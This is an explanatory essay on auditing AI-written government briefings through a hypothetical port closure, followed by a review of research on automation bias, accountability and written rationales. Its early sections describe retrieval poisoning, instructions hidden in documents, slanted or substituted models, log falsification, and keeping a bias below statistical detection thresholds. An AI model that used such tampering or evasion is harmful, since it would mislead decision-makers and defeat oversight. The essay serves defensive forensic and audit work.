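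At a 3% error rate, RAGOrigin would flag about one genuine document in the port case even if only one of the 40 documents that the search found was forged, so somebody would still have to check the originals. The tests were also easier than the port inquiry. They used older models and started from answers that the researchers knew to be wrong, such as the wrong name for a company's chief executive, whereas the port investigator starts from a 70% figure that may have been reasonable.

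### Other places where tampering can enter

An attacker can corrupt an advisory pipeline by forging a document, hiding an instruction to the model inside a genuine-looking one, changing the system prompt, or substituting a different model. Someone involved in training the model can make it favour one side. A staff member can alter the draft before the minister sees it.

| Where tampering enters | Record field that could reveal it | What could stay hidden |
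|---|---|---|
| Planted document | Retrieved documents, with hashes to compare with the issuers' originals | Who planted it, or a falsehood in a document from a genuine issuer |
| Instruction hidden in a document | The extracted text that the model received, beside the original file | An instruction worded like ordinary content |
| Changed system prompt | Full text and version history | A change by a supplier that keeps the text secret |
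| Substituted model | Model version, backed by attestation or saved sample answers | A swap between neighbouring versions |
| Model trained to favour a side | None directly | The slant itself, because the version and hashes would all be correct |
| Staff edits | Raw output beside the version the minister read | Spoken advice, and whether an edit was dishonest or merely clumsy |

The port file may contain a case of the last kind. At 09:40 the adviser cut a paragraph on uncertainty. She may have wanted to alarm the minister or to fit the briefing on two pages, and the record would look the same either way.

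A slanted model is the hardest to trace because the cause is in its training. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) compares methods for tracing malicious code suggestions to the training files that caused them. All the methods need the candidate training files, which a ministry that rents a model doesn't have. The ministry can use the record to identify which version to ask about, but only the developer could investigate further.

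False reassurance may also be harder to catch than a false alarm. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave language models notes about computer code and asked whether the code was vulnerable. Notes that falsely stated a safety check was present cut detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. Notes that falsely reported a missing check never significantly reduced accuracy, often because the model looked for the check and found it. Cargo inspections differ from code review, but a forged certificate declaring a contaminated cargo clean could plausibly slip through in the same way. It would also be less likely than a false alarm to prompt an inquiry, because until people fall ill there is little reason to investigate why a port stayed open.

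In an inquiry, a ministry with thousands of records will probably use AI to review them. Liu and Gao found that when notes were falsely reassuring, checking each one separately and then showing the model which ones had failed raised one model's accuracy by 12 points. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and not statistically significant.

### A slant too small to see in one decision

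The methods above work best when the tampering noticeably changes an answer. A patient attacker could instead bias every briefing slightly, so that each is defensible on its own and the tampering shows only in the overall pattern.

Suppose honest advice would favour closing the port in 50% of comparable cases, and the tampered pipeline favours it in 55%. An auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the lean if it exists (80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. The number of decisions needed is:

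```
n = ((1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / (0.55 - 0.50))²
  ≈ 780
```

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. A minister who made one such decision a week would need 15 years to make enough of them. Detecting a lean of 60% would take about 190 decisions, and detecting one of 52.5% would take about 3,100, because halving the lean's distance from 50% roughly quadruples the number needed.

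Even 780 is optimistic, because it assumes the auditor knows the honest rate is 50%. If he has to estimate it from an office with an untampered pipeline, he needs about 1,560 decisions from each office. The decisions also have to be comparable. A minister may make hundreds of choices a year, but port closures, budgets and appointments don't share an obvious "side" that an attacker would favour.

Pooling decisions helps if many offices use the same pipeline. Twenty port authorities that each make 40 similar decisions a year would produce 800 in total. But if the attacker slanted the advice to only one of the 20, the pooled rate would be 50.25%, and detecting that would take more than 300,000 decisions. Testing each office separately avoids this dilution but leaves only 40 decisions a year per test, and at a 5% false-alarm rate, an average of one in 20 unaffected offices would look suspicious.

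Rerunning archived requests on another model is more promising, because it compares both models on the same cases. Suppose the two models disagree in 10% of cases, with only the ministry's model favouring closure in 7.5% and only the other model favouring it in 2.5%. The difference is still five points, but about 300 archived cases are enough to detect it, because cases where the models agree no longer obscure the pattern.

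This comparison can't show which model is slanted, so the auditor should use several models from different developers. Those models might still share a bias from similar training data. They would also receive the same archived documents, so if the slant came from the documents, every model might reproduce it and the pipeline would appear untampered.

### Detecting, attributing and undoing

Detecting tampering means establishing that somebody interfered, attributing it means finding what they changed and who did it, and undoing it means reversing the effects. The 780-decision test only detects tampering. The same is true of *RevPRAG* (2024), which examines a model's internal activity for signs that planted text shaped an answer. In tests on three older models, it caught between 97.2% and 98.5% of such answers. The port reruns trace the high estimate to a document, but not to a person. To identify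 the person, the investigator would need the index's log of who uploaded the file.

Undoing an attack can be fairly easy once the planted texts are correctly traced. When Zhang and colleagues deleted the texts flagged by RAGOrigin, the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. When they deleted those flagged by RAGForensics, one attack still worked at least 69% of the time. The RAGForensics paper proposes deleting the suspect texts, asking the question again, and treating the error as the model's own if it persists. These results weaken that test, because the error may persist if the tool missed some of the planted texts.

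Undoing the decision is harder, because the ministry can reopen the port but can't give the shipping company back the two weeks it lost. The minister can at least reconsider from the 30% estimate she recorded before reading the briefing, which the forged report didn't influence unless it had already reached her some other way. Without that entry, she would have to recall what she thought before she learned that the cargo was clean.

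If the inquiry starts after 18 months, the ministry may have deleted the logs and the supplier may have withdrawn the model. *AttnTrace* (2025) proposes using an open model as a stand-in when the original is unavailable, and RAGOrigin's results barely changed across seven different stand-ins. A stand-in can therefore help find a planted document, but it can't establish what estimate the original model would have given without that document. For a decision as serious as closing a port, the ministry should probably do the 20 unchanged reruns on the same day and save the answers.

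Those reruns also offer some protection against an attacker who controls the logging software. Such an attacker could give the model the forged report but log a harmless document instead. Every hash would match, and the investigator would find nothing wrong with the sources. But if 20 reruns from the logged inputs gave estimates of around 35%, the original 70% would suggest that the log was false or that the adviser had kept the most alarming of several drafts. Either way, the investigator would have reason to check copies that the attacker couldn't reach, such as the supplier's log or the search software's history. A careful attacker could still defeat this check by logging a different set of inputs that also produces 70%.

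A minister might fairly question the value of finding the tampering after the port has closed, since diagnosing failures better doesn't automatically mean preventing more of them. Canale and Soulis had five models watch agents, with one chance to intervene before an irreversible action. One of the best models at diagnosing failures afterwards was the worst at preventing them.

The forged report may also have affected decisions other than the one about the port. The investigator can search every other decision record for the report's hash and find, for example, that six more briefings used the report, including two for decisions that the ministry hasn't yet made. The ministry can stop those two decisions and reopen the other four. The search would miss a copy in which the attacker had changed a single comma, because its hash would be different. To find that copy, the investigator would have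 to search the documents' text, so the ministry would need to have kept the documents.

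## Whether having to justify a decision reduces automation bias

The port investigator found the forged report two weeks too late, but the minister would have learned that the inspectorate had no record of it if she had telephoned them before signing. Advocates of decision records hope that requiring a rationale will prompt such checks, because they think people examine automated advice more carefully when they know they must explain their decisions. Psychologists have tested this theory since the 1990s, mostly on students at simulated aircraft controls.

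### The cockpit experiments

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the kind of task used in much of this research. A student used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever the plane passed a marked point on a map, and responded when any of several gauges went into the red. An automated aid announced most of these events and recommended what to do. The students knew that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right, so they could check any instruction at a glance.

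In one study, Skitka gave half of 80 students an automated aid. The aid gave no prompt during six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. During another six events, the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed an average of 3.92 of the six. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

These students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%. Distrust alone evidently didn't make them look at the gauges. The aid was useful overall, since students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it. An accountability rule therefore has to make people check the aid, because one that made them ignore it would have done more harm than good.

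That study did not test accountability. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick did so in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), again using a simulated flight task. They told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance, and others that they would have to justify their accuracy, their speed, or how well they tracked the target. Another group did not have to justify anything. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy missed fewer events when the aid gave no alert and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. Accountability for speed or tracking did not have this effect.

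The wording of a rationale form therefore matters. If the minister has to state on the port form whether she acted promptly and consulted the right departments, she will probably focus on those two things. A question about which of the 12 documents she opened would be closer to the conditions that worked.

A second signature may be a poor substitute for having to justify a decision. Skitka also compared two-person crews with people working alone, and the crews were just as likely to miss events and follow wrong instructions. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions but no less likely to miss events.

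The evidence from professionals is less encouraging. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave airline-type flight scenarios to pilots who were used to automated cockpits, and found that making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported a similar pattern among students and pilots. But careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Professionals may also already feel answerable for their work, in which case an experimenter's instruction would add little. A minister who expects questions in parliament could be in the same position.

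The other experiments are small. Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students identify targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less accurate aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable.

Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, searched for published studies of accountability in people working with automation and found only that experiment and the one from 2000, though he seems to have missed the research on pilots. He then ran his own experiment, in which 40 people played a simulation alongside an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how many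 resources they shared and in both partners' scores. They did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their choices, which was the most direct measure of whether the warning had made them feel accountable. Wilkins also points out that nobody knows how long such effects last. This matters for decision records because an official might fill in the same form every week for years, while an experiment takes an hour or two.

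### When accountability makes judgment worse

Psychologists have studied accountability between people much more thoroughly than its effect on automation bias. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed this research and concluded that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thought only under fairly specific conditions. People have to learn that they are accountable before they form an opinion, not know what their audience thinks, and have to answer for how they decided rather than for how things turned out. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and has a legitimate reason to ask.

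Philip Tetlock said in an interview with Government Executive (2017) that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice." He added that people need to respect the audience and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

His explanation is that people prefer to avoid mental effort. If they know what the audience wants, the easiest response is to agree with it. If they have already committed to a position, they put their effort into defending it, which psychologists call defensive bolstering. But if they are uncommitted and can't guess the audience's view, they have to anticipate objections from several directions, and in doing so they may find the flaws in their own reasoning.

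The port case could easily fall on the wrong side of each condition.

| Condition | An arrangement that meets it | An arrangement that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| She knows beforehand that she must explain | The form arrives before the briefing does | Lawyers ask for a statement once the shipping company complains |
| She doesn't know the audience's view | A reviewer whose opinion of the closure she can't guess | A prime minister who has already called for the port to close |
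| She answers for her process | "What did you check, and what did you find?" | "Did closing the port turn out to be right?" |

Conformity is probably the greatest danger in government, where officials usually know what their superiors want. Wilkins similarly objects that one of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions, an unknown audience, is unrealistic for most people who answer to managers or voters. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of accountability among managers, found that being accountable could lead them to emphasise information acceptable to their own constituency over the most accurate information. In an advertising agency, for example, the research department is likely to favour numbers, and the creative department empathy and personal judgment. Asking people from each to justify their decisions could push them further towards their own department's style. If the minister's colleagues regard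 AI briefings as modern and rigorous, a required rationale could make her lean more heavily on the 70%, because they would find that answer easiest to accept.

Accountability can also make people give weight to irrelevant details. In 1989, Tetlock and Richard Boettger asked people to predict students' grades from a mix of useful information, such as how many hours the student studied, and irrelevant facts. The irrelevant facts made predictions less extreme, especially among people who had to justify their predictions. Those people seem to have tried harder to use everything they were given. This matters for AI-written briefings because a language model can easily produce any amount of plausible detail. A paragraph about the ship's ownership might lead a conscientious minister to give too little weight to a decisive laboratory result.

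Hall (2015) lists other harms that researchers have linked to accountability, including more age stereotyping, wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations. None of these studies involved AI advice, but they show that extra pressure to explain doesn't reliably produce better judgment.

The preference for process over outcome is also less settled than the 1999 review suggests. Tetlock later helped run a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants. Forecasters held accountable for their accuracy were more accurate than those held accountable for their reasoning process, and the gap grew over time. Those accountable for process shared their knowledge more usefully. But forecasters answer many questions and learn how each one turned out. A minister who closes a port once has no series of results to learn from, so a question about process is still the better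 choice for her.

### Written reasons in clinics

The strongest field evidence on written justifications comes from a trial of antibiotic prescribing that Daniella Meeker and colleagues published in 2016. They randomly assigned 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians, to combinations of three interventions or to none. The interventions were meant to reduce antibiotic prescriptions for respiratory infections that antibiotics don't help, such as colds.

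In one intervention, clinicians who ordered an antibiotic for one of these infections had to type a reason, which went into the patient's record. If they left the box blank, a note that no justification had been given went into the record instead. Clinicians who cancelled the order didn't have to write anything. Over 18 months, inappropriate prescribing in this group fell from 23.2% of visits to 5.2%.

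Much of that fall would have happened anyway, since the rate in the control practices dropped from 24.1% to 13.1%, perhaps because clinicians there knew researchers were watching. Requiring a justification reduced the rate by about seven percentage points more than in the control practices. Another intervention, which emailed clinicians a comparison of their prescribing with that of the best performers, reduced it by about five points more than in the control practices, without asking anyone for a reason.

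The effect faded once the requirement ended. In a 2017 follow-up, Jeffrey Linder and colleagues reported that inappropriate antibiotic prescribing in the justification group rose from 6.1% to 10.2% over the next 12 months, while the control group's rate continued to fall, from 14.2% to 11.8%. The rate rose less in the group that had received the comparison emails, from 4.8% to 6.3%. Having to write reasons had apparently changed clinicians' prescribing more than their beliefs about antibiotics.

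This is good evidence that requiring a reason can change decisions, but not that it improves thinking. A clinician might cancel the order after reconsidering the evidence, or just to avoid typing a reason. Both are equally good for the patient because the antibiotic was unnecessary, as the researchers already knew. But nobody knows in advance whether the port briefing is right, so a rule that discourages one option by adding effort could push the minister towards a mistake.

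Drug safety alerts show that requiring a reason can become a weak safeguard. Many hospital systems warn doctors about possible drug interactions and require a reason to dismiss the warning. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of such alerts in 2006 and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Many of those overrides were sensible, because the systems also warned about trivial risks. But when warnings arrive all day, doctors soon type a few characters to dismiss them out of habit.

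The reasons can still be useful to whoever maintains the software. In *Cranky comments* (2019), Skye Aaron and colleagues searched clinicians' free-text override reasons for signs of annoyance to find malfunctioning alerts. A doctor who types that the patient had the organ an alert concerns removed years ago is reporting a fault in the alert. Likewise, if six officials complain in their rationales that the briefing tool ignores recent inspections, the ministry should check the retrieval software even if none of them changed a decision.

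### When only disagreement needs a reason

An organisation that wants consistent decisions may ask for a reason only when an official departs from the AI's recommendation. New Jersey's bail law has a rule like this. A judge who sets release conditions contrary to the recommendation from a pretrial risk assessment has to explain why in the release order, but the law requires no such explanation from a judge who follows it. (These tools use facts such as past convictions to score how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again.)

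A simple calculation shows why such a rule could increase deference. Suppose the minister thinks there is a chance *p* that the briefing's recommendation is correct. A wrong decision costs 100 units in either direction, and writing a reason for rejecting the recommendation costs her 10 units of time and trouble:

```
expected cost of following  = 100 × (1 - p)
expected cost of departing  = 100 × p + 10
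```

Without the extra 10, she would follow the recommendation whenever she thought it at least 50% likely to be right. With it, she follows the recommendation at 45% or more, so she sometimes acts on advice she believes is probably wrong. If the written reason also exposes her to blame, and the total burden of disagreeing rises to 40, she follows the recommendation at 30% or more.

Requiring a reason for either choice restores the 50% threshold if both reasons are equally hard to write. But if "the briefing recommended it" is an acceptable reason and takes her only 2 units of effort, while a reason for departing from the briefing still takes 10, the threshold rises only to 46%. A form that requires a reason for either choice should therefore also require at least one piece of evidence from outside the briefing.

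Kentucky's experience suggests that the effect is real but can wear off. A 2011 law made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions. It set release without money bail as the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants and required judges to give a reason for departing from it. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), a study of more than a million criminal cases, found that judges' bail decisions changed significantly after the law took effect, although the number of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. The changes then eroded as judges returned to their old habits, which suggests that having to write a brief reason does little to deter departures once it becomes routine.

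Agreeing with a tool can also protect a judge from blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Alex Albright compared Kentucky cases in which judges received a recommendation with similar cases in which they did not. Lenient recommendations made lenient decisions considerably more common in borderline cases. Albright argues that judges who follow a lenient recommendation are less exposed to blame if a released defendant commits a crime. Whatever the form requires, closing the port after a 70% briefing is much safer for the minister's career than leaving it open. The calculation above may therefore understate the pressure to agree.

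None of this evidence isolates the effect of requiring judges to give a reason. Kentucky's law introduced that requirement together with the mandatory assessment and the default, and Albright's comparison concerns the recommendation itself. An ideal experiment would give every judge the same tool and require only some of them to write a reason.

A 2020 study by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova is also somewhat reassuring. It examined a tool that scores calls to the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. For the highest scores, staff need a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation. For a time, a software fault caused the tool to display some wrong scores. The study found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when departing from it required approval. Staff could do this because they had other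 information, including the call itself and the family's records. The minister also has other information, in the 12 documents, but she can't use it to check the briefing if she never opens them.

### From gauges to fluent prose

Few experiments require people to justify following a language model's advice. The closest recent work varies the stakes instead. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could answer or decline each question. The AI's advice was usually wrong, but access to it almost eliminated their willingness to decline. In versions with nothing at stake, people with the AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so some must have given up answers they would have got right on their own.

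Rewarding participants for accuracy led them to seek the advice less, decline to answer somewhat more often, and get more answers right. But they still declined far less often than people who had no AI. The reward resembles the kind of accountability that worked in the flight simulator, though participants did not have to explain their answers, and the researchers did not record whether they checked the advice elsewhere. The lesson for a rationale form is to include "the evidence doesn't settle this" among the possible answers. A minister who picks it could hold one ship offshore for testing instead of closing the whole port.

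Other experiments have changed the advice rather than what the person has to do. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a 400-person trial of three ways to reduce reliance on AI advice without requiring a written reason: a standing disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis classified the effects of the interventions as positive in seven cases, negative in five, and absent or unclear in six. The participants in 20 of the studies were novices, so even the successful interventions might not work for experienced professionals.

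The cockpit results apply only in part. Accountability motivated those students, and there is no obvious reason why it would motivate a minister less. But the students could find the correct answer on a gauge a few centimetres from the aid, while a minister has no gauge for the true probability that a cargo is contaminated. Checking the 70% could take hours of reading, and automation bias seems to be more common when advice is hard to verify. A motivated minister with ten minutes might reread the briefing carefully and become more confident in it.

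Language models also produce advice that is harder to judge than an instruction to press the wrong button, which was entirely wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that an answer can be partly correct. The port briefing might describe 11 documents accurately but base its conclusion on a misreading of the twelfth, so a minister who spot-checked three claims would probably find no errors.

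A bigger difference is that the student had to justify the cockpit aid's instruction, whereas a language model supplies a justification with its answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from prepared AI responses. When the responses contained an explanation, sources or both, participants were more confident in their answers, rated the AI's justification more highly and were less likely to ask follow-up questions. An explanation on its own increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, whereas sources were associated with less reliance on wrong answers.

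The minister could therefore complete her form by paraphrasing the briefing, and may sincerely believe the reasoning is her own. This is the main reason to doubt that just requiring people to give reasons will work as well with language models as accountability did in the simulator. It would be better to ask for something the briefing can't supply, such as what she concluded from a document she opened herself. Recording her view before she reads the briefing serves a similar purpose.

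Reminding people of their responsibility seems even less effective. In an experiment on choosing job applicants with automated help, people told about the system's errors checked its output more thoroughly, but people told about their own responsibility did not. Printing "the minister remains accountable for this decision" at the top of every ministry briefing would probably have little effect. A line stating that the tool has twice overlooked recent inspections would probably do more.

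Researchers could test the effect of required reasons directly by giving officials AI-written briefings and randomly assigning them to write no reason, a reason only for departing from the advice, a reason only for following it, or a reason either way. If 60% of officials would normally follow a wrong briefing and a required reason cut that to 50%, the researchers would need about 390 people in each group, or roughly 1,550 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is far more than the 52 and 40 people in the experiments above, but a government that plans to impose the requirement on thousands of staff could easily recruit that many. Each official should also judge a correct briefing, because if the researchers tested only wrong advice, a rule that made people reject good advice along with bad would look like a success.

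## What a written rationale shows about the decision

A written rationale could be useful as evidence of how the official reached a decision, even if requiring one never improved any decision. But when the minister writes that the inspection report persuaded her, she is making a claim about her own mental processes, and people can be sincerely mistaken about those.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked directly.

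Another of their examples is closer to the port case. Researchers asked 60 students to estimate how people had behaved, on average, in three experiments. Some of the students first learned what one participant had done. This information strongly affected some of their estimates and had no effect on others, but they reported relying on it moderately every time. If the minister wrote that she gave the 70% "some weight", her statement would likewise be poor evidence of how much the figure affected her decision.

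Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often infer what probably influenced them, as an outsider would. In one test, students read an extract from a novel, and 86% of those who saw a description of a baby's messy crib said it had increased the extract's emotional impact. Removing the description made no measurable difference to that impact. Students who read the shorter version predicted almost the same effect that the others reported. On this theory, people report a cause correctly when it is noticeable and plausible. The minister could probably identify a positive laboratory test as a cause, but she might miss the effect of seeing 70% in the briefing's first line.

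This research has critics, and Nisbett and Wilson themselves acknowledge picking situations in which they expected people to be wrong. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stockings study are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal. In a book that Dewey reviews in *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious*, Ben Newell and David Shanks argue that much of the evidence for unconscious decision-making fails to replicate. The minister may therefore know exactly why she closed the port, but an investigator can't tell this from her rationale alone.

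### Reasons for choices people had not made

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. Each person saw 15 pairs. For three of those pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the person the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

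Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% counting those they reported afterwards. In the other cases, they usually explained a choice they had not made, and some cited features that only the wrong face had. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society that later interviews ruled out the possibility that people had noticed but been afraid to say so.

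Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, found the same effect with shoppers tasting jam and smelling tea. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the experimenters swapped cinnamon-apple jam for bitter grapefruit.

A minister has more at stake than someone choosing jam and is unlikely to forget whether she closed a port, but she could easily forget her first estimate. If an official changed the recorded estimate from 30% to 55% and asked her a year later why she had been so worried, she might sincerely explain a worry she never had. An investigator therefore shouldn't treat a confident, detailed rationale as more truthful than a hesitant one.

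### When giving reasons makes a choice worse

Analysing the reasons for a judgment can also change it. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared 49 students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who analysed the reasons for their preferences agreed less with the experts than those who did not. In a second study, of 243 students choosing college courses, analysing reasons moved choices further from expert opinion, as did evaluating every attribute of every course. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons drew attention to poor criteria, while evaluating every attribute made the options seem more alike.

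This is a weak argument against requiring reasons for policy choices. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) assume that people often form satisfactory preferences when they aren't asked for reasons. That is plausible when they are choosing jam, but there is no similar reason to trust a minister's instinct about contamination.

The finding probably applies better to an experienced inspector who senses that something is wrong with a cargo but can't say what. If she has to justify her suspicion before recording it, she may drop it for something easier to put into words. She should record her estimate before her reasons. The course study also suggests that asking the minister to score all 12 documents could dilute strong evidence with irrelevant details.

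### Rationales written by a model

The minister could also ask a language model to write her rationale. Peer review gives some idea of how common this might be, because reviewers have to write reasons for accepting or rejecting papers. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language models had written or substantially altered 6.5% to 16.9% of the text in reviews for several AI conferences. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline. Officials may behave differently, and the 2024 figure could be well out of date.

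That method estimates a share across thousands of reviews and can't identify which ones a model wrote. Detectors do judge individual texts, but in a 2023 test, seven of them wrongly flagged as AI-written an average of 61% of essays by people writing English as a second language. Newer detectors may be better, but a 100-word rationale gives them little text to analyze.

Ministers have always signed text that other people drafted, so using a model isn't necessarily dishonest. The danger is that the minister signs reasons she didn't have. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same recommendation can rest on different values. An AI adviser might tell a parent to turn down a promotion because time with the children matters, or because refusing now leaves the parent free for a bigger offer later. When the study's 121 participants chose which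 of three AI advisers to consult, they most often picked the one that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision. Agreeing with a conclusion is evidently separate from agreeing with the reasons for it. If the minister closed the port mainly because she feared a public inquiry, a model drafting her rationale from the briefing would probably write about public health instead.

A keystroke history could show that a decision-maker pasted in the whole rationale at once. That would be a reason to ask where the text came from, but she might have copied it from her own notes. If she retyped a chatbot's answer from her phone, the history could look like ordinary writing. Even a history full of pauses and corrections shows only how she composed the text, perhaps long after she had decided.

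Questioning a minister in person can establish whether she understands her stated reasons and can defend them. Her answers are much weaker evidence that those reasons led to her decision. Johansson's participants gave their mistaken explanations aloud, moments after choosing, and a minister has time to study her rationale before an interview.

Specific questions on the form make invented answers easier to expose. If the decision-maker has to name the person she telephoned at the inspectorate, an investigator can ask that person whether they spoke. But a model could also fill in the form, and a false name would go unnoticed if nobody checked the answers.

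### Recording a judgment before seeing the advice

The best remedy is the commit-first record, because it doesn't require the minister to explain her own mind. With her 30% on file, an investigator can measure how far she moved. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

```
weight of advice = (final - initial) / (advice - initial)
                 = (60 - 30) / (70 - 30)
                 = 0.75
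```

A weight of 0 means the minister's estimate didn't move, and a weight of 1 means she adopted the briefing's figure. She moved three quarters of the way, so her weight is 0.75. The measure is undefined if her first estimate equals the advice, and it is unstable if the two are close. If she had started at 68% and ended at 72%, her weight would be 2, even though she had barely changed her mind.

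A high weight doesn't prove that she deferred too much, since a reliable positive test could justify it. It also doesn't prove that the briefing caused the change, because the adviser might have phoned her between the two entries. The 0.75 is more worrying when combined with other evidence. For example, the port file shows that she decided 16 minutes after opening the briefing. If she opened none of the 12 documents in that time, she probably accepted the briefing's claims without checking them.

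The measure is more useful over many decisions with known outcomes, because it can then show whether the minister is telling good advice from bad. She is if her weight averages 0.8 when briefings are right and 0.3 when they are wrong, but not if it averages 0.75 in both cases.

Researchers rely on first judgments for the same reason. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had people decide before seeing the AI's advice. This let many of them measure how often people switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, and how often they kept a right answer when the AI was wrong. Without a first answer, researchers can't tell whether a person already agreed with the AI or followed its advice.

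Officials can also game a commit-first record. A minister who knows that the tool tends to give high figures could enter 65% every time and appear independent. Committing publicly could also encourage her to defend her first estimate instead of reconsidering it, which is known as defensive bolstering. The ministry could reduce this pressure by sealing the estimate, with a timestamp and a salted hash, until after the decision.

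### Whether deciding first improves the decision

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran the best-known test of this idea in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI gave advice and misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the questions. The analysis covered 199 people.

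Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which were meant to make them think. They either decided first and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or clicked a button to see it.

| When the AI was wrong | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed its choice of ingredient to remove | 64% | 48% | n/a |
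| Removed the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed its whole suggestion | 30% | 26% (not a significant fall) | n/a |
| Got the whole answer right | 3% | 9% | 18% |

Forcing clearly helped people reject a wrong choice of ingredient, but people with no AI still did much better on these questions. The results pool all three designs, which did not differ significantly, so they can't show the effect of deciding first on its own.

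Across all questions, people removed the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it, which is not a significant improvement. A 19-point gain on a quarter of the questions should have raised the overall rate by nearly five points, so people may also have rejected more good advice, though the differences are too small to be sure.

The evidence that people dislike forcing is also weaker than some summaries suggest. Participants rated the forcing designs 3.62 out of 5 and the simpler ones 3.78. The difference was not significant, though they did find forcing more complex. Participants tended to handle wrong advice best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. Those who enjoy hard thinking liked forcing significantly less, even though they gained the most from it.

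Later results are mixed. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the methods that helped. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making psychiatric violence-risk decisions, in which three forcing methods did not reduce bias from AI recommendations. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles that language models play in decisions, notes that some studies found forcing could make automation bias worse. Commit-first records are therefore better justified by what they let an investigator measure than by any improvement in decisions.

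### What the form should ask

The minister still has to explain why she moved, and the wording of the form affects how much of her explanation anyone can check.

| Format | What an investigator can check | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | Whether the stated facts are true | She paraphrases the briefing |
| Strongest contrary evidence | Whether she missed something stronger | She picks an objection that is easy to dismiss |
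| What would change the decision | Whether she acts if it happens | She names something that will never happen |
| Which AI claims she checked, and how | Call records, document access logs, the people she contacted | She checks only trivial claims |

Free text is still useful because the real reason may not fit any of the other questions. The question about checking has a precedent in forensic psychiatry. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* describes professional guidance that requires experts to separate verified from unverified information, state what they left out, and explicitly link their data to their opinion.

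Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, makes the best case for asking what would change the decision. Lumbroso proposes that each record contain the options, the recommendation, the reasons, the confidence and a "falsifier", which is evidence that would lead someone to revise the choice. A second reader then uses only the record to predict whether the choice would change if a particular fact were different. If an AI made the choice, researchers can check the prediction by changing the fact and running the model again.

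Nobody can repeat a minister's decision under different conditions to test the reason she gave, but later events sometimes test it. If she writes that a clean laboratory result would make her reopen the port, and she keeps it closed after getting one, either her stated reason was incomplete or something else has changed, and an investigator would know to ask which.

Lumbroso relies mainly on their own projects as evidence that such records work. In one software project, a draft record recommended switching an option off by default. A collaborator checked the code and found that the option had been off by default since 2022, so Lumbroso withdrew the recommendation and kept the mistake on file. The collaborator could catch the error because the draft made a claim that someone could check.

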